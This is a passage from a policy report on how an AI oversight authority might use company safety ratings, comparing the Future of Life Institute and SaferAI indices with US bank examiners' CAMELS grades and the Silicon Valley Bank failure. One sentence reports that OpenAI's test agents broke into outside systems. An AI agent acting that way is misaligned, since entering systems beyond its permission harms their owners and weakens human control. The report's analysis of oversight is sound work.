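Anthropic's C+ combines very different kinds of evidence:

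| Domain | Grade | What the indicators cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | Whether and how the company tests its models, and who outside it checks |
| Current harms | B− | Four sets of benchmark scores; product safeguards, incidents and military work |
| Safety frameworks | B− | What the published framework promises, including who decides |
| Existential safety | D+ | Plans, internal controls and research on extreme risks |
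| Governance and accountability | B | Legal structure; three indicators on whistleblowing |
| Information sharing | B+ | Disclosure, voluntary pledges, the survey and positions on new laws |

Only four of the 37 indicators, those based on benchmarks, depend directly on evaluation results. The six risk assessment indicators cover the company's testing, which an authority could check from contracts and test records without trusting the test results. When the letter grades are converted back into numbers, Anthropic averages about 2.6 and OpenAI about 2.1, whether all six domains are counted or the first two are left out. The index is therefore mostly a judgment about companies and their documents, and it would be much the same without the benchmark results.

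The rating is still a poor substitute for a fitness test. Governance makes up a sixth of the grade, and most of that domain concerns whistleblowing. The whistleblowing indicators are useful evidence about whether staff can raise concerns, but no indicator covers the competence or honesty of directors and executives, so a company could appoint an unqualified board and keep its B grade.

SaferAI's governance criteria are closer to what a bank examiner would want, since they cover who makes decisions, who can challenge them, internal audit and board oversight. But the researchers checked only whether a company's framework describes these arrangements. They acknowledge that a company could score well for having thresholds even if it set them too high. The hypothetical Illinois developer that tolerated eight successful attacks out of ten would have lost no points under a criterion that checks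 only whether a threshold exists.

### Two ratings of the same five companies

Five companies appear in both SaferAI's December 2025 scores and the institute's July 2026 index:

| Company | SaferAI, overall | Index, overall | SaferAI, governance | Index, governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% (1st) | 2.66 (1st) | 49% (1st) | B (1st) |
| OpenAI | 33% (2nd) | 2.28 (2nd) | 35% (2nd) | C (2nd) |
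| Meta | 21% (3rd) | 1.32 (4th) | 15% (4th) | D+ (4th) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% (4th) | 2.01 (3rd) | 11% (5th) | C− (3rd) |
| xAI | 16% (5th) | 0.65 (5th) | 16% (3rd) | F (5th) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. With five companies, it is 1 minus one-twentieth of the sum of the squared differences in rank. On the overall scores, Meta and Google DeepMind each differ by one place, so the sum is 2 and the correlation is 0.9.

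That correlation is fragile. It is only 0.7 against the December 2025 index, which is closer in date to SaferAI's scores, because the institute ranked xAI above Meta in that edition. The two ratings are also not independent, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence for the domain on safety frameworks, although the institute's own panel does the grading.

The correlation falls to 0.6 on governance, the part an authority would care about most. Two random orderings of five companies would agree at least that well about one time in six.

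The two raters nearly agree about Meta's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, and rank the companies differently mostly because they disagree about what else should count. SaferAI puts Meta ahead by one point. Stelling and colleagues credit Meta with clearer commitments on modelling threats and on monitoring after release, and mark Google down for discretionary wording such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The institute puts Google well ahead overall, but by only one notch on frameworks (C against C−) and one on governance (C− against D+). Google leads by a full grade or more in each of the other four domains, which cover matters such as research and benchmark performance that SaferAI leaves out.

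Investors have met this problem on a larger scale with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon (2022) compared six ESG rating agencies and found an average correlation of 0.54 between their overall scores and 0.30 between their governance scores. They attributed 56% of the divergence to agencies measuring the same things differently, 38% to agencies covering different things, and 6% to agencies weighting them differently.

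Weights seem to matter little in AI ratings too. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would have ranked in the same order if AI Lab Watch had weighted its seven categories equally. An authority combining ratings should therefore spend little time on weights and much more on what each rater counted as evidence.

Berg and colleagues also found that an agency's general opinion of a company influenced its scores on specific topics. That could happen on the institute's panel, where the same experts may grade a company in several domains. Anthropic leads in five of the six domains, but the published grades don't show whether this is because it is better at most things or because reviewers who respect it give it the benefit of the doubt.

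### Public documents and companies that write for the grader

The raters have no power to demand records. The Future of Life Institute says it must assume that official reports are truthful, and that it can't assess how well companies protect model weights because they rarely disclose this. It adds that its method may undervalue safety culture. A company with good practices can therefore score badly if it publishes little, as with the scores for the White House commitments. SaferAI answers that companies should document these practices publicly, so a low score means that the company's framework, read at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management.

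Companies can also improve a score by writing better documents. Ratings are partly meant to encourage this, and Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". But Stelling and colleagues accept that ratings may encourage promises made mainly for reputation. In their own ranking, SaferAI placed G42 third of 12, above Google DeepMind and Meta, after helping it to write its framework. The paper discloses this, and G42's framework may well be good, but a rater that has advised a company knows what the company needs to write to score well. A bank's auditor would normally have to avoid helping to write documents that it later assesses.

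### Who grades, and who pays

Critics also question the graders' views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its panellists share its concerns. One panellist founded Encode, the group that sponsored California's SB 53, and the index includes an indicator on companies' positions on safety laws. Two other indicators reward companies for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against building superintelligence. A well-managed company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy.

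The institute says it chose panellists for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that it grades against absolute standards. People who know a lot about AI risk are often worried about it, so a panel without strong views might also lack much expertise. An authority could deal with this problem by using the indicators on conduct and ignoring those on opinions.

Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, because their customers can add safety controls of their own. This is a fair point about some product safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had no published safety framework.

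Funding seems to create less of a conflict of interest than it did for credit ratings, since the Future of Life Institute does not depend on fees from the companies it grades. Much of its money came from cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin donated in 2021. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, but it still gave his company xAI an F. In such a small field, the prospect of a job at a rated company may create a greater conflict than donations do. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers on the transparency index, joined Google in October 2025. The team says it had finalised the scores by then and that a colleague reviewed his contributions.

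### Why a pass mark would be a mistake

The simplest way to use a rating would be to refuse a licence to any company below a certain grade. American financial regulators tried something similar with credit ratings. From 1975, they increasingly used the ratings of approved agencies to decide how much capital brokers and banks needed and what money-market funds could buy. This created demand for securities with top ratings, whether or not the ratings were accurate. Issuers paid the agencies and could go to a competitor if they disliked a rating. The official inquiry into the 2008 crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. In 2010 Congress told federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules.

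AI ratings are free of the worst conflict of interest in that story, but that could change. If a licence depended on a grade, companies would pay consultants to raise it, and new raters would appear with more lenient methods. AI ratings also lack a record like the decades of defaults against which anyone could check credit ratings. Even with that record, credit ratings failed when the agencies applied them to a new kind of product.

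Nobody has shown that highly rated AI developers cause less harm. OpenAI came second in the index in the same summer that its test agents broke into outside systems. This doesn't prove the index wrong, since a company with more capable models has more ways to cause harm. A proper test would fix the scores in advance, define which later incidents count, and adjust for how capable and widely used each company's models were. With only nine companies to compare, it would take many years to produce a clear answer.

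A pass mark would also give small errors large consequences. If the mark had been a D, DeepSeek would have failed in July 2025, passed in December and failed again in July 2026. If it had been a C+, OpenAI's result in 2026 would have depended on whether the authority used the institute's table, where OpenAI's score of 2.28 is a C, or the text beneath it, where the same score is a C+.

### Questions the ratings can supply

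Using a rating as one weighted input is less dangerous than using it as a pass mark, but it risks counting the same evidence twice. The authority will read the safety frameworks itself, so SaferAI's score for them would be a second opinion on the same text. If that opinion differed from the examiners' own, it would be a useful reason to look again. A good score should not offset problems that examiners have found.

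The details behind the grades are more useful. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best provision any of the 12 companies had written for each criterion. It would score 51% overall and 75% on governance, where the median was 20%. An authority could turn those provisions into a checklist and ask each applicant why it had not adopted the ones it lacked. An applicant would have a weak case for calling a provision infeasible if a competitor had already promised it. Internal audit would be a sensible place to begin, since seven of the 12 companies scored zero on it.

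The survey can also reveal facts that companies had not volunteered. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing for risks from internal use finished only "after some period of broad internal use". Examiners could ask how long that period was, how many employees had access, and who had agreed to it.

Reviewers could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a release without the executives' agreement, and SaferAI gave the company 11% on governance. An examiner with legal powers could ask the company's councils for the same list of overruled decisions that the authority would request from a foundation or trust. The authority should disregard the 11% if a council had stopped a launch against an executive's wishes, but if the list was empty, a C− for governance might be too high.

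## How bank examiners grade management and what the grades predict

An authority that could question a developer's executives and read its files would still have to turn its findings into a judgment that other examiners could repeat. American bank examiners have done this since 1979 under the system now called CAMELS. They grade a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and give it an overall, or composite, grade. Examiners share the grades with the bank's directors and senior managers but not with the public.

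### Twelve factors and one grade

The standards come from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which American bank regulators coordinate their work. The FFIEC's *Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System* (1996) lists twelve factors for the Management rating:

- oversight by the board and management
- planning for new risks and new products
- internal policies, and whether staff follow them
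- the accuracy and timeliness of the information managers receive
- audits and internal controls
- compliance with the law
- responsiveness to auditors and supervisors
- depth of management and plans for succession
- whether one person or a small group dominates
- reasonable pay and avoidance of self-dealing
- willingness to serve the community's legitimate banking needs
- the bank's overall performance and risk profile

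The factors have no weights or order of importance, and examiners may add others. The FFIEC acknowledged that it could not eliminate subjectivity, and relied on examiners' experience and their knowledge of the bank. To choose a grade, the examiner compares the findings with five definitions:

| Grade | Management and board |
|---|---|
| 1 | Strong. They control all significant risks and have shown that they fix problems promptly. |
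| 2 | Satisfactory. Any weaknesses are minor, and managers are addressing them. |
| 3 | Needs improvement. Their abilities may not suit the bank's type, size or condition. |
| 4 | Deficient. Risk is excessive, and the bank may need to replace or strengthen its managers or board. |
| 5 | Critically deficient. Problems threaten the bank's survival, and it must replace or strengthen its managers or board. |

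Suppose a bank has healthy profits and plenty of capital. Its founder still runs it and has no deputy, and the directors rarely question the founder's decisions. A year ago the internal auditors reported that nobody was checking the limits on large loans, and managers have done nothing about it. An examiner could grade management 2 if they thought the directors were now dealing with the problem, or 3 if they concluded that the board could not control the founder, even though the bank had lost no money.

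The composite grade is not an average. If this bank had a 3 for management and 2s for everything else, its composite could be either a 2 or a 3, although its average would be about 2.2. The FFIEC tells examiners to give management "special consideration" because a bank's ability to respond to changing conditions and new products affects how much supervision it needs.

Debevoise's *What the FFIEC’s Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026) explains that a bank needs at least a 2 on both its composite and Management ratings to count as "well managed". Without that status, its parent company cannot use its full powers to enter other financial businesses or buy financial companies. Grades worse than 2 can also obstruct mergers, slow applications and raise deposit insurance premiums. A composite of 3 brings closer supervision and sometimes enforcement action, although by the FFIEC's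 definition a bank with that rating is unlikely to fail.

### What the overall grade predicts

When the FFIEC proposed changes to CAMELS in May 2026, it acknowledged research suggesting that the existing ratings predict bank failure better than balance-sheet figures alone. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) examined more than 200,000 examinations of about 10,000 banks between 2000 and 2023. About 550 of those banks failed.

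Almost no banks with a composite rating of 1 or 2 failed within the next three years, compared with about 6% of those with a 4 and 30% of those with a 5. In the last year before failure, 70% of failing banks had a 5. Only 7% still had a 1 or 2, as Silicon Valley Bank did.

Correia and colleagues also compared the composite grade with a model based on each bank's income, funding and loan growth, taken from public accounts. The table gives a score called AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bank that later fails looks riskier than a randomly chosen bank that does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecast scores 1.

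| When the bank fails | Composite grade | Public accounts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one year | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| In two to three years | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| In four to five years | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The FFIEC's description is therefore accurate only for the coming year, and even then the grades predicted just slightly better than the public accounts. Further ahead, the accounts predicted better, though adding the grades still improved the forecast.

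The grades predicted failure less accurately over longer periods, partly because examiners gave too little weight to rapid growth. The banks whose lending had grown fastest over three years were the most likely to fail within the next five, but their grades were only slightly worse than those of other banks. Correia and colleagues suggest that examiners may neglect risk in good times, or may find it too difficult, economically and politically, to restrain a bank that seems to be thriving. An AI authority should take this finding seriously, since the leading developers are all growing fast.

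Even an excellent one-year forecast produces many false alarms when failure is rare. A model based on the grades could identify about 75% of coming failures while wrongly flagging just under 1% of the other banks. On average, 29 in every 10,000 banks failed within a year. The model would catch about 22 of them but would also flag up to 100 banks that survived the year.

Tomy (2026), in *Supervising Failing Banks & Bank Supervision as Information Production*, called one year's warning "a low bar", because simple accounting ratios can also predict bankruptcy that far ahead. An examiner might give a 5 only once it is obvious that the bank will fail. Regulators also usually decide when a failing bank closes, so the grade and the closure can both reflect the same official view.

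The comparison is biased against examiners in other ways too. If a bad grade leads a bank to raise more capital and survive, the grade looks like a false alarm. Examiners also prompt corrections to the public accounts that their grades are compared with, which probably makes those accounts a better guide to failure. Correia and colleagues found that corrections after examinations could explain up to half of the fall in failing banks' reported capital over their last five years.

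### What is known about the Management rating itself

All of these forecasts use the composite grade. For the six separate ratings, Correia and colleagues show only that all got worse as banks neared failure, especially capital, asset quality and earnings. That comparison leaves out surviving banks, so it cannot show whether a poor Management rating is a useful warning. Tomy asked the researchers which of the six ratings best predicts failure.

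The FFIEC analysed ratings from 2000 to 2025 and found that management had the most influence on the composite, particularly in recent years. This finding describes how examiners arrive at the composite, and the FFIEC's notice gives no figure for how often banks with poor Management ratings later failed. The Management rating therefore offers an AI authority a model with a much less certain predictive record than the composite.

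Grades also go out of date. According to the Dallas Fed, Rebel Cole and Jeffery Gunther found that a bank's grade began to grow less informative after two quarters, and by the third quarter a model based on public accounts tended to be more accurate. Most banks get a full examination only every 12 or 18 months. An AI authority would need to revisit its grades sooner than that, after any major release or change of leadership.

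### The examiner makes a difference

Sumit Agarwal and colleagues showed in 2014 that federal examiners grade the same bank more harshly than state examiners do. Many smaller banks alternate between the two, so Correia and colleagues could study the effects of strictness. They looked at about 3,600 state-chartered banks in the 2008 crisis, some of which happened to be due for a federal examination in the 18 months after Lehman Brothers failed.

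Banks that had a federal examination in those months received grades that averaged 0.24 points worse over the next few years, and were nine percentage points more likely to get a 3 or worse. Stricter supervision also raised a bank's chance of failing by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 3.4%. It reduced the cost of failures to the deposit insurance fund but also reduced lending by about 6%. Grades can therefore help cause the failures they predict, which would also make it hard for an AI authority to check its forecasts if it restricted every developer with a bad grade.

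*Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) measured how far individual examiners' ratings depart from those expected from a company's figures. It used the Federal Reserve's ratings of bank holding companies, which are separate from CAMELS, and covered 2,593 companies from 2005 to 2023. A model based on each company's previous rating, accounts and market data explained 70–80% of the variation in ratings. Some examiners were consistently tougher than others. Examiners as a group were most lenient during the 2008 crisis, toughest in 2014, and lenient again before the bank failures of 2023.

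Beyhaghi and colleagues argue that the unexplained part contains real information, because examiners' grades differed more from the model's when they visited in person, mainly at companies without listed shares. That would be encouraging for AI, where several leading developers have been private companies, but the average effect of a visit was only 0.027 of a grade. Tomy objects that the unexplained part includes random error and anything the model left out, and that the method makes some results look more certain than they are.

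### The 2026 changes and the complaint of double counting

Banks have complained that management counts for too much in the composite. The May 2026 proposal would have made these changes:

- Examiners would no longer give management special consideration.
- The twelve factors would become eight. The FFIEC would drop succession, responsiveness to auditors and supervisors, service to the community, and overall performance.
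- Weak risk management would generally justify a Management rating of 3 or worse only if it resulted in material financial risk to the bank. Unreliable reporting, failure to safeguard assets or a significant breach of the law could still justify a 3.
- A composite of 4 would require deficient financial performance.

Under these rules, the examiner of the founder's bank would find it harder to justify a rating of 3. The founder's dominance would still count, but the lack of a deputy and the ignored audit report would no longer be factors in themselves. The examiner would have to show that the unchecked loans had exposed the bank to material financial risk.

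The FFIEC argued that the changes would shift attention from paperwork to the problems most likely to damage a bank. It also argued that clearer standards would reduce compliance costs, and that fewer downgrades over immaterial matters might increase lending. It admitted that banks might neglect some controls and that the ratings might become less informative, but thought this unlikely. The proposal discusses these effects only qualitatively. The Management rating had the most influence on the composite, but whether it had too much depends on how well it predicts trouble. The regulators have 25 years of ratings they could use to test this.

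Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency and head of the OCC, thought the May proposal did not go far enough. According to Debevoise, he wanted no single rating to affect the composite disproportionately, except in extenuating circumstances, and said the proposal did too little about "double counting" in the Management rating. For example, if a bank forecasts its cash needs badly, an examiner might lower both its Liquidity and Management ratings for the same fault. The composite would then reflect both lowered ratings, with special consideration given to Management.

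The FFIEC had rejected this complaint in 1996, arguing that one weakness can affect several parts of a bank. That is true, since bad forecasting is evidence both that the bank may run short of cash and that its managers do not watch their risks. But the two bad ratings come from one finding, so anyone who treats them as independent warnings will overestimate how much the examiner knows. Examiners could reduce the problem by recording which finding led to each rating.

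The FFIEC also asked whether a poor Management rating should be rare when all the other ratings are satisfactory. Such a rule would prevent most double counting, but it would also make poor Management ratings rare when they are most useful, while the financial figures still look good. Rossi (2026) made a similar objection to the whole proposal in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, arguing that less scrutiny of management would hide clear signs of future problems. The threshold leaves some room for early warnings because it requires a material risk, not an actual loss.

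Nobody had defined that threshold, however. Campbell (2026), in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire*, reported that banks, credit unions and supervisors all expected the ambiguity to cause trouble. Open Banker's *Litigating Supervisory Ratings* favored letting banks challenge their ratings in court instead of restricting the Management rating.

The FFIEC (2026) announced its final revisions on 4 December. They keep the basic structure of CAMELS and focus on risks that would materially affect a bank's finances, though details may differ from the May proposal. Each regulator must still adopt them. Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026) reports that Gould praised the revisions and expects his office to issue its own proposal soon. Until the office adopts the changes, its examiners will keep using the existing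 system.

### Ten companies instead of 10,000

Correia and colleagues could test the composite grade because they had data on thousands of banks and hundreds of failures. Suppose an AI authority graded ten developers every year for ten years, giving a 3 or worse 20 times and a 1 or 2 the other 80 times, and no catastrophe occurred. At 95% confidence, that record would be compatible with a yearly risk of catastrophe as high as 14% for the badly graded developers and 3.7% for the others, but also with no difference between them. Even these limits are too low, because the calculation treats ten years at one company as ten independent observations.

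The authority could still borrow the method, but it should start from the 1996 text. AI has no equivalent of a bank's accounts, so a threshold like material financial risk would make the Management rating depend on evaluation results. A bad result could then count against both the model and its managers.

Two of the factors that the FFIEC proposed to drop, management succession and responsiveness to supervisors, would also be especially useful for assessing AI developers. The staff revolt at OpenAI in 2023 shows how much can depend on having a successor whom people will accept. The authority would see a developer's responsiveness firsthand, without testing a model.

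With so few developers, the authority could have two teams examine each one and write down their grades before comparing them. If the teams often disagreed about one factor, the authority should rewrite that factor's definition. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the grades were right, because both teams could make the same mistake. Examiners across the United States gave good grades to fast-growing banks in the years before 2008.

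## What the failure of Silicon Valley Bank showed

Examiners also gave Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) good grades while it grew from about $50 billion in assets to more than $200 billion. The bank failed on 10 March 2023, seven months after its first poor grade. The Federal Reserve, which supervised SVB jointly with California's banking regulator, then released letters and ratings that it normally keeps confidential, so outsiders can compare what examiners wrote about the bank's managers with what happened next.

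### From $50 billion to a run

SVB's customers were mostly start-ups and the funds that invest in them. In 2020 and 2021 investors invested heavily in technology companies, which deposited much of the money at SVB. The bank put a large part of these deposits into US Treasury and government-agency bonds, many with more than five years to maturity. The bonds were very unlikely to default, but the price of an existing bond falls when interest rates rise.

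SVB classed most of the bonds as held to maturity, so a fall in their price did not reduce the capital it reported. That treatment is reasonable only while the bank can avoid selling the bonds, and it may have to sell if depositors want their money back. Federal insurance normally covers up to $250,000 per depositor. At the end of 2022, about 94% of SVB's deposits were above the limit, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

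The table draws on the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review and the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General. The grades are CAMELS ratings, and the hedges are contracts that protected the bank's income against rising interest rates.

| Date | The bank | What examiners saw | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Just over $50 billion of assets at the start of 2018 | Volatile deposits from a narrow group of customers | Management 2, liquidity 1 |
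| April 2020 | Almost $70 billion in 2019 | An immature risk department without enough authority or resources | Management 2, liquidity 1 |
| May 2021 | $113 billion at the end of 2020 | Growth outpacing risk management | Management 2, liquidity 1 |
| November 2021 | $209 billion by December | Six faults in how the bank managed liquidity | Decision postponed |
| May 2022 | Begins removing hedges in March; chief risk officer leaves in April | An ineffective board, risk programme and internal audit | None yet |
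| August 2022 | Has removed the remaining hedges in July | The same management faults; bond holdings counted as a strength | Management 3, liquidity 2, overall 3 |
| November 2022 | Deposits falling, funding costs rising | An unreliable model of interest-rate risk | Planned a 3 for market risk, but never issued it |

In August 2022 the examiners also rated the governance of SVB's parent company "Deficient-1", the third of four grades on a separate scale for large banking groups. This grade is for faults that put a company's prospects of staying safe and sound at significant risk. The lowest grade, Deficient-2, is for faults that already threaten its safety.

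On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2 billion of capital. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits. Hewlett (2023), who headed California's regulator, testified that the bank ended that day with a cash balance of about minus $958 million. Customers had asked to withdraw another $100 billion by the following morning, when California closed the bank. Supervisors still rated the bank 2 for both liquidity and market risk.

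### What the examiners wrote about management

On 31 May 2022 the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) and California's regulator sent SVB's directors a ten-page letter. It contains much of what an AI authority would hope to learn from a governance inspection:

- The directors had "not provided effective oversight" of senior managers and lacked experience of large banks.
- The board's risk committee had not met the chief risk officer without other executives present. It relied heavily on the chief executive's opinion of that officer's work.
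- Internal auditors had left the risk department out of their plans for 2020 and 2021, despite signs that it was weak.
- Executives' pay did not clearly depend on managing risk.

The examiners were right, and the faults had consequences. According to *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's review, the formal limit that the bank's board set on interest-rate risk covered only the effect on income over the next 12 months. A longer-term measure, which showed how much rising rates would hurt the bank, had breached its limits for years. The risk committee knew about the breaches, but the reviewers found no evidence that managers had told the full board.

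Managers also made the risk look smaller by changing their models. In April 2022 they assumed that deposits would stay at the bank for longer, which reduced the measured risk although the bank still held the same bonds. In October they changed two assumptions in a test of how the bank would cope with heavy withdrawals, cutting the cash it appeared to need by about $13 billion. An AI developer could similarly redefine a threshold after a bad test result, which is another reason to demand dated versions of its framework.

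The bank did not change its pay system for some time after the criticism. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* records that directors chose not to cut bonuses over the weak risk programme, fearing that executives would leave. The bank was redesigning its bonus system when it failed, and it paid some bonuses for 2022 on the day it closed.

### The case that supervisors acted too slowly

The Federal Reserve's review concluded that its staff had found many of the important weaknesses but had not acted with enough force or speed. In February 2021, after an inspection of SVB's technology, staff considered lowering the Management rating to 3 and told the bank to expect an enforcement action, but they neither lowered the rating nor took the action. In autumn 2021 a new team considered a governance rating of Deficient-1 but spent nine more months gathering evidence. The agreement that would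 have required SVB to fix its governance was still a draft when the bank failed.

Staff told the reviewers that since 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more proof before criticising them. The review says that the effect on SVB is hard to judge, but the missed downgrades are consistent with what staff described.

Faster action may not have saved the bank. By the end of 2021 SVB already held $98 billion of held-to-maturity bonds, and an earlier downgrade, in autumn 2021, would not have reversed those purchases. A downgrade in February 2021 would have had a better chance. SVB applied that month to buy the parent company of Boston Private, a bank with about $10 billion of assets, and the Federal Reserve approved the purchase in June. A Management rating of 3 might have delayed the purchase and made the directors more cautious about growth.

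SVB's response to the May 2022 letter is a reason to doubt governance requirements, because it shows that a company can make good progress on its governance findings while its main risk gets worse. The bank hired risk officers from larger institutions, compared its procedures with the rules and wrote plans to close the gaps, much as the examiners had asked. But in July it removed the rest of its interest-rate hedges.

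Secrecy also discouraged officials from acting. SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, had been a director of the San Francisco Federal Reserve Bank since 2019. The Inspector General heard of no case in which this influenced supervision. But officials who considered removing Becker from the Reserve Bank's board after the ratings discussions decided against it, partly because his departure might have revealed the confidential downgrade. An AI authority could avoid this problem by keeping serving executives of AI developers off its own board.

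### The case that they examined the wrong things

The Inspector General agreed that supervisors should have acted earlier, but added that the large-bank team concentrated on risk-management processes and paid too little attention to the bank's finances. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, leaving aside four on consumer protection. Sorted by subject, they support the criticism:

| Subject | Open findings |
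|---|---|
| Technology, data security and outside vendors | 15 |
| Liquidity | 6 |
| Board, internal audit and the risk programme | 3 |
| Lending and capital planning | 3 |
| Money-laundering and sanctions controls | 2 |
| Interest-rate risk | 1 |
| Trust services | 1 |

Supervisors made their only finding on interest rates in November 2022, and it concerned the bank's model. In June 2022, surveillance staff elsewhere in the Federal Reserve had listed SVB's parent among the institutions with the largest unrealised losses on bonds, and cautioned that such institutions might have to sell at a loss if deposits left. But the August ratings letter described SVB's cash and bonds as partly offsetting the risks of its growth.

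The team's most damaging choice was to examine governance and liquidity before interest-rate risk. It discussed a full examination of interest-rate risk in 2022 but postponed it to later in 2023. The governance work produced accurate findings, but it took time that the team could have spent on the bonds.

Kupiec (2023), an economist who testified to the Senate, went further, saying that none of the supervisors' communications addressed the actual risk in SVB's funding, its exposure to interest rates or its true need for capital. That is too strong, because supervisors warned the bank in their November 2021 letter that recent deposits were mostly uninsured, and in a letter a year later that its model gave a false sense of safety when rates were rising. But Kupiec is right that examiners had little excuse for missing the losses, because SVB reported the market value of its bonds every quarter.

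In testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023), the banking lawyer Jeremy Newell said supervision had come to resemble "examination-as-management consulting", and he wanted a structural reform to direct examiners towards core financial risks. The 15 findings on technology and vendors seem to support his description, but the earlier regional team's ratings weaken his argument. Those examiners did look at the finances, and they found the usual figures reassuring. They rated management 2 largely because profits were good, and liquidity 1 because SVB had plenty of bonds it could supposedly sell.

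Both criticisms seem correct to us. Examiners who had calculated the bond losses could have used the governance findings to predict that SVB's managers would handle the losses badly. But those findings alone did not make anyone hurry. When supervisors chose a rating of Deficient-1 in August 2022, they agreed that the bank's safety did not appear to be threatened.

If the FFIEC's proposed test of material financial risk had applied in August 2022, SVB's examiners might have left the Management rating at 2 instead of downgrading it, because they had not recognised such a risk. That downgrade was the only clear warning in the bank's ratings.

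### A second review and the argument over deregulation

The dispute has continued. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* calls the first review hurried and limited in scope, and explains why the central bank ordered another. Bowman announced the early results in September 2026 (*Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*, 2026). The reviewers found that supervisors knew, or should have known, about SVB's key vulnerabilities, according to *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (Times of Oman, 2026). *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (EconoTimes, 2026) dates this to at least nine months before the failure, which fits the surveillance warning of June 2022.

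Some senators see the new review as an attempt to shift blame. In a February letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), they argued that the deregulation Michelle Bowman had voted for as a Federal Reserve governor was a key contributor to the failure. In another letter, which the committee published in June, the senators questioned the independence of the consulting firm Bowman had hired. They said the firm appeared to have deep connections to Randal Quarles, the former vice chair who designed the deregulation.

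The documents support part of the senators' argument. In 2018, after Congress relaxed the law, the Federal Reserve raised the size threshold for its stricter supervisory programme from $50 billion to $100 billion. The Fed's first review estimated that this delayed stricter supervision of SVB by at least three years. But deregulation cannot fully explain what happened after the stricter team took over, because that team had far more staff time and still postponed the examination of interest-rate risk.

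### When a company outgrows its supervisors

SVB grew while it was in the regional programme, but the time examiners spent on it fell from 7,919 hours in 2019 to 6,872 in 2020. The recommended time for liquidity, the risk that eventually caused SVB to fail, was 50 hours a year. This figure came from a scheduling model that officials said had been built for small banks. When the pandemic began, the Federal Reserve classed the bank as low risk and cancelled five examinations.

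SVB passed $100 billion in assets in December 2020, but the stricter rules applied only once its four-quarter average passed that threshold, in the second quarter of 2021. The San Francisco office had asked for 12 more staff that March and received approval in stages. The new team was not complete until August 2022, more than a year after the handover. In that time, the bank grew from about $161 billion to $211 billion.

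Staff described a "cliff effect" between the two programmes. Senior officials had not wanted regional examiners to impose the stricter standards early, so nobody prepared the bank or built the new team in advance. The new examiners inherited a satisfactory rating that was only months old and felt they needed extra evidence to overturn it.

AI developers can outgrow rules even faster. The main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws depend partly on revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer that earned $400 million in 2027 and $5 billion in 2028 would not have those duties until January 2029, whatever it had built. The trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested would work better for a company growing that quickly because it also counts planned spending for the current year.

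The permanent teams that the advocacy group ARI proposes would avoid most handovers. An AI authority would still need to watch companies approaching the threshold and recruit examiners before those companies crossed it. It should also let a new team decide its own first grade for a company without having to prove the previous team wrong.

### Where the comparison fails

SVB's examiners missed a loss they could have estimated with simple arithmetic. A bond's duration, measured in years, is roughly the percentage of its price it loses when its yield rises by one percentage point. If SVB's $98 billion of held-to-maturity bonds had an average duration of six years, and their yields rose by 2.5 points in 2022, the estimated loss would be 6 × 2.5 = 15% of $98 billion, or about $14.7 billion.

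At the end of 2022, SVB's unrealised loss on its bonds was about $15.2 billion, and its equity was $15.5 billion. Selling all the bonds would therefore have wiped out nearly all of its capital, before any tax effects. Outsiders could also see the problem, although Bloomberg Law reported that SVB's last annual report omitted a measure of interest-rate risk that the bank had published for ten years.

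Examiners could use the arithmetic to estimate how badly a run would hurt the bank, though not when depositors would run. There is no agreed way to make a similar estimate for an AI developer. An evaluation might show that a model completes six of ten simulated attacks on a computer network, but nobody can convert that result into an expected loss and compare it with a buffer like a bank's capital. An AI authority could therefore follow only part of the Inspector General's advice. It could spend more time on the risks themselves, but it would have no figure comparable to the $15.2 billion.

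The Federal Reserve's lesson about speed applies more easily to AI developers, because an authority can act on a weak board or an ignored auditor without such a figure. But if it waited for proof that a developer's weak governance had become dangerous, the harm might happen first. It should therefore decide in advance how long a developer may keep operating without fixing a serious governance fault, and set a shorter limit for fast-growing developers.

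## How much can be judged without evaluation results

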